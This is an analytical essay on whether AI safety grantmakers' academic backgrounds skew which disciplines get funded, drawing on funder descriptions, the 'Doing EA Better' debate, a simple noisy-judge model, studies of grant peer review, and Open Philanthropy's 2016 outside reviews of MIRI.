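# How the Expertise of Grantmaking Staff Shapes Which Disciplines AI Safety Funders Support

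## The argument, the funders and the people who judge the grants

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on AI systems, policy, law and the training of new researchers. Philanthropists fund a good part of this work, and they rely on small teams of grantmakers, who investigate proposals and recommend whether to fund them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who had just left such a job, guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people do this work worldwide, but warned that the figure came from twenty minutes of counting. By his account, the group directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than a billion in 2026.

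Critics think the academic training of the few people who judge grants has skewed AI safety funding. They argue that grantmakers who studied computer science or philosophy can judge proposals in those fields, so those fields get the money while law, history or political science get too little. But several other causes could produce the same pattern of grants. Testing this staff-expertise argument starts with who decides on grants and how.

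### From proposal to payment

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. A staff member, the grant investigator, finds a person or organisation worth funding, talks to them and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If the colleagues agree, an investigation follows. It typically lasts one to three months, takes about twenty hours of the applicant's time, and covers the planned work, the case for its impact, the likely obstacles and the budget. The investigator then writes a fuller case for the grant, and a manager and the senior leadership often decide within two weeks.

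The proposal then goes to the body that holds the money, for instance the Good Ventures Foundation, which does the legal checks and gives formal approval. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that get this far receive funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. Proposals that fail nearly always do so earlier, while staff are considering them.

An investigator's knowledge therefore affects whom they think of calling, which weaknesses they notice and how well they can argue the case to their superiors. Hazell stresses that a large part of the job is explaining and advocating for grants, because a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months in a sub-area may not look so to a chief executive with many other duties. If the investigator cannot tell a strong proposal in constitutional law from a weak one, their superiors are poorly placed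 to catch the mistake.

A funder's policy determines how far its decision-makers defer to program officers, the salaried grantmakers who are each responsible for one area of giving. In what Open Philanthropy called a project-based approach, program officers search for projects and the decision-makers evaluate each project themselves, so the decision-makers' knowledge matters as well as the officers'. At the other extreme, Open Philanthropy relied almost entirely on a program officer's judgment for up to 10 percent of the officer's grants, which could go through a much shorter approval process with basic checks for risk to the organisation.

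Coefficient Giving may require an independent reviewer when an investigator has a conflict of interest. Its published process has no similar step for an investigator who lacks training in the applicant's field, though the investigator is free to consult others. Investigators also get little feedback afterwards that could correct a bad judgment. Most grantees don't have to submit a formal written report, and the investigator checks in with them about every six months. Investigators may never hear from the applicants they turned down.

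All this describes passive grantmaking, in which staff judge the proposals that arrive. Hazell contrasts it with active grantmaking, in which staff decide what the field lacks and then find people to provide it. An active grantmaker might sketch a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or design a call for proposals on a neglected problem. Passive grantmakers can also shape projects by asking for a different budget, a longer grant or an extra hire. Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient Giving's technical team whom Hazell quotes, spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals.

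Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and only occasionally runs open calls. Staff who know nothing of a field may therefore never think to look there, which leaves critics with no rejected application to cite as evidence. In an open call, the same staff might misjudge an application from that field, but there would be a record of the rejection.

### Five funders

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Hazell ranks it first among AI safety funders by a wide margin. In a 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving said it planned to spend about $1 billion that year across AI safety and catastrophic biological risks.

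The other four are much smaller, and Hazell describes each in a line. Longview Philanthropy advises major donors on AI safety and has its own AI program. Its advisers have to satisfy multiple donors, who may want different things.

The Long-Term Future Fund accepts applications on a rolling basis. Its fund managers cover AI safety and other causes that affect the far future, so a small group may review proposals from very different fields.

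At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, temporary evaluators called recommenders directly shape the allocation of grants. The work is part-time, so people with other jobs can do it.

Macroscopic Ventures makes both grants and investments in AI safety and related areas, so it can fund work that suits a company better than a charity.

### Who has led the grantmaking

Public biographies describe the training of six people who have led AI-related grantmaking at Open Philanthropy and its successor since 2015. Nick Beckstead joined in 2014 and managed grants in machine learning for AI safety, among other areas. According to his *About Me* page, he has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers and was a fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was then a research centre at Oxford. Luke Muehlhauser joined in 2015 and later led the work on AI governance, which covers the laws, policies and institutions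 around AI. He had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation in Berkeley. His Coefficient Giving profile lists no degree and describes his research on the social sciences, animal consciousness and forecasting before he led a team.

Ajeya Cotra, who led the technical AI safety program in 2024, has a degree in electrical engineering and computer sciences, according to METR, the AI evaluation organisation where she now works. The program's two current directors are both economists. According to their Coefficient Giving profiles, Peter Favaloro has a master's in economics and a first degree in public policy, and worked at the investment firm Bridgewater, while Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan has a doctorate in economics and has held posts at Oxford. From 2018 to 2024, Claire Zabel ran the team that worked to increase the number of people and organisations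 working on global catastrophic risks. She now leads special projects focused on the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon. According to Coefficient Giving, both her degrees are in Earth systems.

"Technical and philosophical" describes Beckstead and Cotra well, but it fits the two economists badly. It fits Zabel only if Earth science counts as technical, and Muehlhauser is hard to classify. The junior grantmakers' backgrounds are just as mixed. Hazell has a master's in a social science, Ben Goldhaber has a degree in foreign service, and Aidan Ewart came from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic.

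The six have more in common in their careers than in their degrees. Beckstead, Muehlhauser, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Zabel all came from a handful of institutions close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. None of the six biographies mentions earlier employment in government, legal practice or journalism. The biographies are short and leave things out, but "generalists from a small circle" is more accurate than the critics' label. Hiring has also begun to change. In 2026 Coefficient Giving put its U.S. policy work, formerly part of Muehlhauser's portfolio, under a new head whom a colleague praised for his expertise in national policymaking.

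### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the staff-expertise argument runs as follows:

1. Funders employ very few grantmakers.
2. Those few have training in a narrow set of fields.
3. When they meet an out-of-field proposal, one in a discipline where they have neither training nor working experience, they judge it badly or do not judge it at all.
4. Money therefore goes to the disciplines the staff know, beyond what the merits of the available work would justify.

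Hardly anyone disputes the first step. A billion dollars divided among Hazell's 30 to 60 people is about $17 million to $33 million each. The biographies only partly support the second step.

In the third premise, "badly" and "not at all" have different consequences. A grantmaker who judges legal scholarship badly will fund some poor work and reject some good work, while one who declines to judge it will only turn work away. The conclusion therefore follows much more directly from refusals to judge than from errors in judgment.

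The fourth step needs a benchmark, because a large share of grants for computer science does not by itself show a disciplinary skew. Computer science may offer most of the work worth funding. Two economists run a program that pays for machine-learning research, which is hard to explain if the step is taken literally. A defender of the argument could answer that others set the program's remit before the economists took over, or that people learn a field on the job. The second answer weakens the argument, since a grantmaker who can learn machine learning could presumably learn some administrative law.

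### "Doing EA Better" and the replies

The fullest version of the complaint appeared in January 2023, when about ten anonymous effective altruists posted *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words. Most of the group worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, and many had backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences. They described the typical member of the movement as a graduate in analytic philosophy, mathematics, computer science or economics. That description fits the Open Philanthropy biographies better than "technical and philosophical" does. They wrote that grantmakers appeared to have very similar backgrounds and opinions. They also found it suspicious that the movement's calculations favoured paying philosophers and computer scientists like the movement's own members.

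Their best evidence concerns disciplines that the movement had overlooked. Specialists in disaster risk reduction, for example, distinguish a hazard, such as an earthquake, from people's vulnerability to it, and hold that reducing vulnerability usually does more good across many hazards at once. In the essay, they complain that effective altruists were still sorting risks by hazard decades after specialists had stopped, without having read the literature and answered it. The group thought the movement had also neglected futures studies and the social study of science and technology. In one anecdote, a young effective altruist with a background in disaster risk was repeatedly told to leave that field for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

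These examples show neglect by a movement, but not that a grantmaker received a good proposal from disaster studies and failed to recognise it. Much of the essay blames "value-alignment", its term for loyalty to a package of favoured views, rather than ignorance. Hiring sociologists who share those views would solve the problem of a funder who cannot follow the sociology, but not that of a funder who understands it and dislikes the conclusions.

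The group's proposed remedies included hiring domain experts over loyal insiders, peer review by specialists from outside the movement, and lotteries among proposals that had passed a basic screen. It also wanted to split up the big funders and have grant decisions made collectively.

John Halstead, who had written at length on climate risk, gave the longest reply in the comments. He wrote that research on whether diverse groups think better is of mixed quality, and that some of it supports the opposite conclusion. He noted that nobody was asking for more religious fundamentalists or Trump supporters, and said that in his experience shared values make it easier to work together. He also accused the group of choosing its experts selectively, since it cited the climate scientists Johan Rockström and Tim Lenton but set aside most climate economists. The writers conceded that they had overstated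 the case for diversity "along essentially all dimensions", but they kept their position on climate, answering that standard economic models handle extreme scenarios poorly.

Another commenter thought the proposals would undo each other, because an organisation that hired many outsiders and then let its staff run it democratically would soon stop being an effective altruist organisation. The commenter did agree that the movement should draw more on domain expertise. The argument was mostly about democracy, politics and diversity in general, and neither side paid much attention to whether a philosopher can assess a grant in political science.

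A follow-up post the same month, *Doing EA Better: grant-makers should consider grant app peer review*, did address grant decisions. It recommends a system like that of the U.S. National Institutes of Health, where panels of outside scientists score and criticise applications. The funder would still choose the topics and make the final decision. In a light version, three chosen experts would answer a ten-minute questionnaire, and in a heavy one, a full panel would meet. The author warns that cliques of experts could capture the money and that reviewers in a small community could trade favours. The author also admits to having no evidence that the system would work.

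In a forum thread, *Concerns over EA's possible neglect of experts*, one participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already sent many of its research reports to external reviewers, but wanted to see the reviewers' comments. Another suspected that the organisation picked reviewers who were already interested enough in effective altruist thinking to engage carefully. This commenter acknowledged that doing so biases the sample, but added that a hostile expert who misreads the report is no use either. Reviewing a research report is also a different task from deciding on a grant.

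### What else could explain the pattern

Funders may have considered which work matters most and concluded that it is largely technical. Berger and Oehlsen set out such a strategy for Open Philanthropy in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They put the gravest risks first, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control over AI systems, and are usually sceptical of regulation that would not reduce such risks. To show that they support experts who disagree, they cite two groups they had funded whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier. That example concerns a disagreement about findings and does not show how many disciplines the funder considers.

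If strategy explains the pattern, funding should depend on the topic. A lawyer working on loss of control would get money, and a computer scientist working on some smaller harm would not. If staff expertise explains it, the lawyer should fare worse than an equally good engineer working on the same problem. Another test would be whether funding changes when new staff work under an old strategy. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because the people who judge proposals often help write the strategy, and their expertise may already have shaped what they consider important.

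One possible reason that non-technical disciplines receive few grants is a shortage of good applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes wide gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries but also software to secure AI development, so the shortage is not confined to the humanities and social sciences. If this explanation is right, non-technical disciplines would make up a small share of applications, but their applications would succeed about as often as equally good technical ones. Advertising in law schools should then raise the number of legal grants even if the staff stayed the same. If the staff-expertise argument is right, most of the extra applications would fail.

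Both counts are flawed, because the staff whose judgment is in question also decide what is "promising", and scholars who expect a refusal may not apply. *Doing EA Better* describes experts in neglected fields who gave up on the movement or kept away from it. Their absence would make a problem with staff judgment appear in the counts as a shortage of applicants.

*Donors' preferences and the law.* Hazell reports that donors sometimes have firm preferences against work a grantmaker would like to support. This was not a large problem for him, though he knew others for whom it was. U.S. law also limits lobbying by charities, so Coefficient Giving, which can fund projects that involve lobbying, has to choose the legal structure carefully. These constraints should depend on the activity and its political leaning, so a political scientist's study would pass while a lobbying campaign run by engineers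 ran into trouble. One would also expect grantmakers to favour some proposals that they could not get approved, and donors with different preferences to fund those proposals.

The 99.5 percent approval rate at the final stage does not rule this out, because experienced staff know what a donor dislikes and drop such proposals long before final approval. Evidence would have to come from internal notes or from the grantmakers themselves.

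In its 2026 hiring notice, Coefficient Giving called itself "acutely capacity-constrained" and advertised for more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists. While he worked there, Hazell regularly saw it reject proposals that were plausibly good enough, or leave them waiting too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them. The organisation then paused its open call in AI governance, partly to free staff for active grantmaking.

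If grantmakers lacked only time, every discipline would suffer, including machine learning, and hiring more people with the same training would help them all. If the staff-expertise argument is right, the same hiring would increase total spending but leave the balance between disciplines roughly unchanged. In support of the time explanation, Hazell observes that a week of shallow investigation by a grantmaker can turn up exciting opportunities in an area the team had never examined, which suggests that some blind spots need attention more than they need a specialist. But he also thinks that expertise in, say, information security lets a grantmaker find projects others would not.

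The two causes probably work together. An unfamiliar proposal takes longer to assess, so a team short of time has a reason to leave it until last, even when everyone on the team could judge it given a month.

Most of these tests need a list of rejected proposals, sorted by field and scored by someone other than the funder, but funders seldom publish their rejections. There is also hardly any independent research on AI safety grantmakers. Public information comes largely from the funders' own pages, former staff such as Hazell, and critics, several of whom have depended on grants themselves. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe. *Doing EA Better* asked funders to commission outside evaluations, within six months, of how well their grantmakers predict which projects will succeed.

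## What happens when people judge proposals outside their own field

Grantmakers can under-fund fields they don't know without being careless or prejudiced. Even a judge who treats every discipline alike will approve fewer proposals from an unfamiliar one if the funding bar is high. A small model shows how, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any funder's records.

### A fair judge with a blurred view

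Suppose the quality of proposals follows the same bell curve in every field, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge sees only a signal, which equals quality plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The value of s is small in a field the judge knows well and large in an unfamiliar one, because there the judge cannot tell a standard method from an odd one, or a real gap in the literature from a false claim of one.

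A proposal may look brilliant only because of lucky noise, so a sensible judge adjusts the signal towards the average. The best estimate of the proposal's quality is the signal divided by (1 + s²), so the judge adjusts more when the signal is noisier. The judge funds a proposal when the estimate exceeds the bar, which is 1 here. With no noise, 16 percent of proposals would pass.

With s = 0.5, the signal has to exceed 1.25. Signals have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), or about 1.12, so about 13 percent of proposals pass. With s = 2, the signal has to exceed 5 but the standard deviation is only about 2.24, so about 1.3 percent pass. The field with s = 0.5 therefore gets about ten times as many grants, even though the two fields are equally good and nobody is prejudiced.

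Strong proposals lose the most as s increases. A proposal of quality 2, better than about 98 percent of its field, has a 93 percent chance of passing when s = 0.5 and a 7 percent chance when s = 2.

| Noise (s) | Share passing, bar at 1 | Average quality of those that pass, bar at 1 | Share passing, bar at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.45 | 71% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.32 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.16 | 87% |

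The few unfamiliar proposals that pass also turn out somewhat worse on average, at 1.16 against 1.45 for the familiar ones. If the funder's staff compared the two groups of grantees a few years later, they might conclude that they had been too generous to the unfamiliar field, when they had actually missed nearly all the good work in it.

A low bar reverses the effect. With the bar at −0.5, the judge rejects only proposals that look clearly bad, and in an unfamiliar field few proposals look clearly good or bad. About 71 percent pass in the familiar field and 87 percent in the unfamiliar one. The staff-expertise argument therefore holds only if the funder is selective. Coefficient Giving appears to be, since Hazell saw it reject plausibly good proposals.

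Advice helps by reducing the noise. If advice lowers a judge's noise from s = 2 to 1, about 8 percent of proposals in the unfamiliar field pass, and if it lowers the noise to 0.5, the full 13 percent pass. Reaching 1 is fairly easy because, when the two people's errors are independent, it takes an adviser whose own noise is about 1.15, who need not be a leading authority. Reaching 0.5 takes an adviser with noise of about 0.52, who knows the field almost as well as the judge knows the familiar one, and the judge is then mostly passing on the adviser's opinion.

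These results assume that judges know how unreliable their impressions are outside their field. A judge who took every signal at face value would fund about 33 percent of proposals in the unfamiliar field and 19 percent in the familiar one. Many of the extra grants would be mistakes, since the unfamiliar proposals that passed would have an average quality of about 0.5, well below the bar. Whether judges fund too few or too many proposals outside their field therefore depends on how much they discount their own impressions, which can't be determined from a model.

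The model leaves out two other tendencies. Judges may prefer their own kind of work whatever its quality (favouritism), or mark it down because they can see its flaws (severity). Suppose a computer scientist must choose between a machine-learning proposal and a legal one. Poor information hurts the legal proposal when the bar is high, favouritism hurts it at any bar, and severity helps it. A lawyer's advice would give the computer scientist better information but would not change any preference for machine learning, and the lawyer may favour law.

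### Specialists know more and favour their own

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) is the best-known attempt to separate reviewers' knowledge from their favouritism. It uses records of the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score applications and reject more than 80 percent of them. Li concluded that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

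In a working draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) assembled almost 100,000 applications with the names of everyone who sat on each committee. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused the effect of being related with the effect of being good. Some committee members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of long-serving ones.

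Li also needed to measure the quality of unfunded applications. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it even without the grant. So she matched application titles to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, and counted the papers' citations.

Such data can distinguish knowledge from favouritism because a better-informed reviewer helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, while a biased reviewer helps both or hurts both. Li found evidence of both knowledge and favouritism. Each additional long-serving member who was related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality. One such member also made the committee more than 50 percent more sensitive to quality, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts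 Are Biased* (2013).

Li did not think the NIH would do better with neutral outsiders. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of her published article, gives her estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent. This small loss suggests that the remaining scientists on an NIH committee can judge most of the proposals they review. A funder with nobody from the field on its staff could lose much more.

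In Li's formal model, a committee can learn from a biased reviewer as long as the bias is moderate, because it knows roughly how much to discount the reviewer's advice. Above a certain level of bias, the reviewer would recommend nearly everything in the field, so the committee ignores the advice and funds none of it. A grantmaker who suspects that every historian will praise history may likewise ignore historians' advice.

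A second large study covers a private foundation, whose position is closer to that of AI safety funders. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The foundation is a Danish funder of mostly medical research, and it accepted 17.4 percent of the applications in the sample. The researchers used a language model to measure how closely each reviewer's publications resembled each proposal, and counted the reviewer as an expert in the closest quarter of pairings. They then followed the funded projects for at least five years.

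Proposals that an expert scored one step lower on a five-step scale went on to produce 20 percent fewer publications and 63 percent fewer citations. Non-experts' scores had no significant relation to publications, citations or public attention. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence over the decision, but they predicted these outcomes no better than other reviewers. A funder therefore cannot make up for missing expertise by recruiting eminent people from the wrong field.

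The experts were accurate when they gave a proposal a bad score but made large errors when they gave a top one. Favouritism would explain those errors, and so would an honest belief that their own subject matters more than it does. Franzoni and colleagues also found signs that non-experts undervalue worthy proposals, and they suggest bringing in extra reviewers whenever a proposal falls outside the committee's expertise.

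The comparison is less secure because foundation staff chose which reviewer read each proposal. Mainstream proposals may be both easier to predict and more likely to reach an expert. To remove this problem, Franzoni (2025) registered a randomised trial, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, in which biomedical scientists predict the impact of a proposal that is either close to their own work or more distant from it. She planned to collect at least 490 predictions by early 2026. The registry entry dates from December 2025, before any results were available.

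### Specialists can also be the harshest judges

In the best experiment on the subject, judges gave lower scores to work closer to their own, the opposite of what favouritism alone would produce. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of its researchers, some who worked on the disease in question and some who did not, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reading it.

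Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own research. The closest pairings scored 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones in the strictest analysis, and 1.1 points lower in a looser one. The standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, so the quality of the proposals cannot explain the gap.

Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice problems that others miss. Almost any medical scientist can appreciate why a cure would be valuable, but only someone in the field will notice that the assay will not work. They also considered self-interest, since a reviewer might want to hold back a competitor. But the effect grew steadily as proposals got closer to the reviewer's own field instead of jumping for direct rivals, and it was similar for junior and senior reviewers.

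Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) found the same tendency in ordinary reviews, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, they analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly gave harsher scores, although the seniority of reviewer and applicant could change the pattern.

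These results are evidence against the staff-expertise argument. If AI safety grantmakers behaved like the medical researchers, those with a background in computer science would judge computer science proposals most harshly and approve law proposals with little scrutiny, which would skew funding away from their own field.

As a rough estimate from the model, severity as large as that in the medical school experiment would shrink the unfamiliar field's disadvantage but not remove it, if judges discount their impressions of unfamiliar work. The gap in that experiment is about a third of a standard deviation. Raising the bar for the familiar field by that much cuts its pass rate from 13 percent to about 7 percent, which is still five times the 1.3 percent in the unfamiliar field. If judges instead take their impressions of unfamiliar work at face value, the unfamiliar field already has an advantage,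 and severity adds to it.

The spread of the medical researchers' scores should show whether they discounted their impressions of unfamiliar proposals. In the model, a judge who discounts gives estimates half as spread out in the unfamiliar field as in the familiar one, because most unfamiliar proposals end up near the average, while a judge who takes signals at face value gives scores twice as spread out. Boudreau and colleagues found the same spread at every distance between the judge's expertise and the proposal, most likely because their outsiders were not very far outside the field. Still, the result does not support the idea that unfamiliarity makes judges cautious.

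It is harder to say why specialists favoured their own field at the NIH but marked it down at the medical school. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in committee. Knowing the names cannot fully explain the difference, since Gallo and colleagues found that experts scored more harshly even when names were visible. Discussion may matter more, because a specialist who privately gives a proposal a middling score may still be the only committee member able to defend it. An application from a field with no specialist on the committee has no defender. However, experts at the Novo Nordisk Foundation gave slightly better scores than non-experts even before the committee met, so discussion cannot fully explain the difference either. Specialists are sometimes harsher on their own field and sometimes more generous, and nobody has reliably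 shown where to expect each.

### How much does a specialist see?

The specialist in the model, with noise of s = 0.5, is more reliable than the reviewers researchers have studied. The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. In the model that share is 1/(1 + s²), which is 80 percent when s = 0.5 and 20 percent when s = 2.

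*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier estimates of a single reviewer's reliability, which range from 17 to 37 percent at the U.S. National Science Foundation and are 26 percent at the Austrian Science Fund and 29 percent at a Norwegian funder. In the model, the American figures correspond to noise of between 1.3 and 2.2. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 75 percent, the level researchers usually call good. The model's well-informed judge therefore resembles a large panel more than any one person.

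Reliability was lower still in a 2024 trial in the humanities and social sciences. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had 323 applicants to an interdisciplinary programme review one another's 140 proposals, and each proposal received about ten reviews. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) attributes 20 percent of the variation in scores to differences between reviewers and only 8.9 percent to differences between proposals, which corresponds to noise of about 3.2.

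The gap between a specialist and an outsider may therefore be narrower than in the illustration. If the specialist's noise were 1.3 and the outsider's 2.2, the specialist would pass about 5 percent of proposals and the outsider about 0.8 percent. That is still a sixfold difference, but the specialist's field would also lose most of its good proposals.

The conversion is rough because agreement among reviewers is a poor measure of accuracy. They may agree because they share a mistaken belief, or disagree because they noticed different real flaws.

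Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications at four Norwegian funders. They expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed slightly less. This result does not show whether specialists have better information, because people who know nothing and all award an average mark will agree perfectly. In the model, two judges' discounted estimates of the same proposal differ by exactly as much on average when s = 2 as when s = 0.5.

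Studies that follow projects afterwards are more informative, and they suggest that panels can partly predict which projects will do well. In *Does peer review choose the best science?*, which covers NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications among funded projects, even after adjusting for the scientists' earlier records. Franzoni and colleagues, reviewing this literature, note that NIH panels' rankings are a good guide near the top but a weak one near the cut-off, where most of the hard decisions fall.

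### Proposals that belong to nobody's field

Interdisciplinary proposals are a natural test because almost every reviewer lacks expertise in some part of them. In a 2016 *Nature* paper, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua reported that interdisciplinary research has "consistently lower funding success". Direct evidence of this kind is rare. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) identifies only two earlier papers that observed reviewers' decisions on interdisciplinary work, both concerning research proposals. Most studies use published articles, which leaves out the work that reviewers rejected.

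A lower success rate for interdisciplinary proposals is consistent with reviewers having poor information about them, since grant programmes tend to set a high bar. It could also occur because reviewers favour their own disciplines, or because interdisciplinary proposals are weaker on average.

In the medical school experiment, Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. For the 689 evaluations with enough background data, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, other things being equal, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. The experiment did not randomize novelty, so this is weaker evidence than the result on closeness, and very novel projects may really be worse. But together the two findings suggest that reviewers score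 established work in other people's fields generously and untried combinations of subjects harshly.

For AI safety, whether a proposal combines fields in an untried way could matter more than which discipline it comes from. A political scientist's standard study of AI legislation would count as established work from another field. A legal historian's proposal to use the history of maritime insurance to study loss of control over AI would be an untried combination. Both computer scientists and legal historians might rate it poorly, so adding a lawyer to the staff would help the historian less than the critics suppose.

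In the Volkswagen Foundation's usual process, which ran alongside the trial, staff removed about half of the proposals within each discipline, so a field they knew poorly could not disappear at the first stage. Such a rule guarantees each field a share of the places, but not grants of equal quality. If the model's judge had to fund the best-looking 13 percent of proposals in each field, the grants in the familiar field would have an average quality of 1.45 and those in the unfamiliar field 0.72.

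### From academic panels to small teams of generalists

The reviewers in these studies were rarely far from their own fields. Boudreau and colleagues warn that their reviewers were all accomplished medical researchers and that the distances between them resembled those between subfields of one science. One of the most remote pairings that Franzoni and colleagues describe is an endocrinologist reading a proposal on brain disorders. A computer scientist reading a proposal in constitutional law is much further from their own field. The loss of information is probably greater at that distance. It is harder to say whether the leniency would persist, because someone who cannot follow a proposal at all may stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

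Grantmakers do have more time than reviewers. The average workload in the Novo Nordisk data was about 73 applications a month, whereas a single investigation at Coefficient Giving can take months. A generalist can learn a good deal in that time or find someone to ask. But grantmakers investigate only the proposals they have decided deserve it, and they form that first impression as quickly and with as little knowledge as any reviewer.

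Small teams also have fewer judgments to average, so individual mistakes matter more. At the medical school, about 14 people read each proposal, and even with that many, the closest experts' ranking of a proposal differed from the whole group's by an average of 32 places out of 150. Panels judge some AI safety competitions, but an ordinary grant usually depends on one investigator and a few managers. If they all trained in the same subjects, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding a colleague with the same training will cancel out few of them.

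These studies also measured success differently than an AI safety funder would. Li judged quality by publications and citations, and Franzoni and colleagues mostly did the same. Specialists may be good at predicting citations partly because they and their colleagues do the citing. An AI safety funder wants to know whether a project will reduce the risk from AI, and a professor of administrative law may be no better at judging that than a thoughtful generalist. The professor can still say whether the legal reasoning is sound and whether someone has already done the work, but the funder's staff would have to judge the rest.

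Favouritism might also follow social ties and shared opinions. Full-time grantmakers have less to gain from favouring their own field than an NIH reviewer does, because they have no laboratory that benefits when the field attracts money. But Li counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer has cited the applicant's work, and citation reflects acquaintance and shared opinions as well as shared training. Among AI safety funders, the corresponding tie may be membership of the effective altruist circle from which several of the senior grantmakers came. A political scientist from inside that circle could then do better than an engineer from outside it, and counting grants by discipline would miss the bias.

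## Open Philanthropy's outside reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2016 to 2019

A funder that knows too little about a field can consult people who know more. Open Philanthropy did this on an unusual scale in 2016, when it sought outside reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Luke Muehlhauser had once run, to help it decide on a grant. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published a reply. No other AI safety funder has left such a full record of how it used external advisors.

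### Mathematics for an ideal reasoner

MIRI's researchers feared that engineers would make dangerous mistakes in designing advanced AI unless someone first worked out mathematically how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. They called this work agent foundations.

One of its research problems is logical uncertainty. In standard probability theory, the chance that some remote digit of pi is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because logic determines the digit. A reasoner who can't do the calculation should presumably put the chance at about one in ten, but nobody had a satisfying theory of such estimates. Another problem is reflection. A program that rewrites itself might need proof that its new version is trustworthy, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a sufficiently powerful, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency.

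MIRI's research sits between logic, computer science and philosophy, and the institute had little contact with universities. Open Philanthropy called the research "especially difficult to evaluate" and found few people with the right background to assess it. Nick Beckstead, who trained as a philosopher and was then the program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

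### Who read what, and what they had to answer

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, since the funding would pay for more hires like them. The selection also excluded older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisors.

Christiano was one of four such advisors who took part, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two outside reviewers read each of three papers, but only one read the paper on reflection, because qualified reviewers were so hard to find. The fifth result, logical induction, was unpublished and confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Afterwards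 the staff and the advisors spent a day discussing their impressions.

The outsiders and the advisors had different questions to answer, according to an email from Beckstead that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). Beckstead wanted the outsiders to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to get, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He wanted only the four advisors to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. They also had to say how much progress the papers made on MIRI's own terms.

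Beckstead then asked MIRI to predict the reviewers' verdicts. This was a clever precaution because if an applicant says beforehand that experts will dislike the work even if it is good, the funder has some warning about how to interpret a bad review, and the applicant can't invent that excuse later. Soares gave a probability for each kind of response to each paper, and he expected most reviewers to be indifferent.

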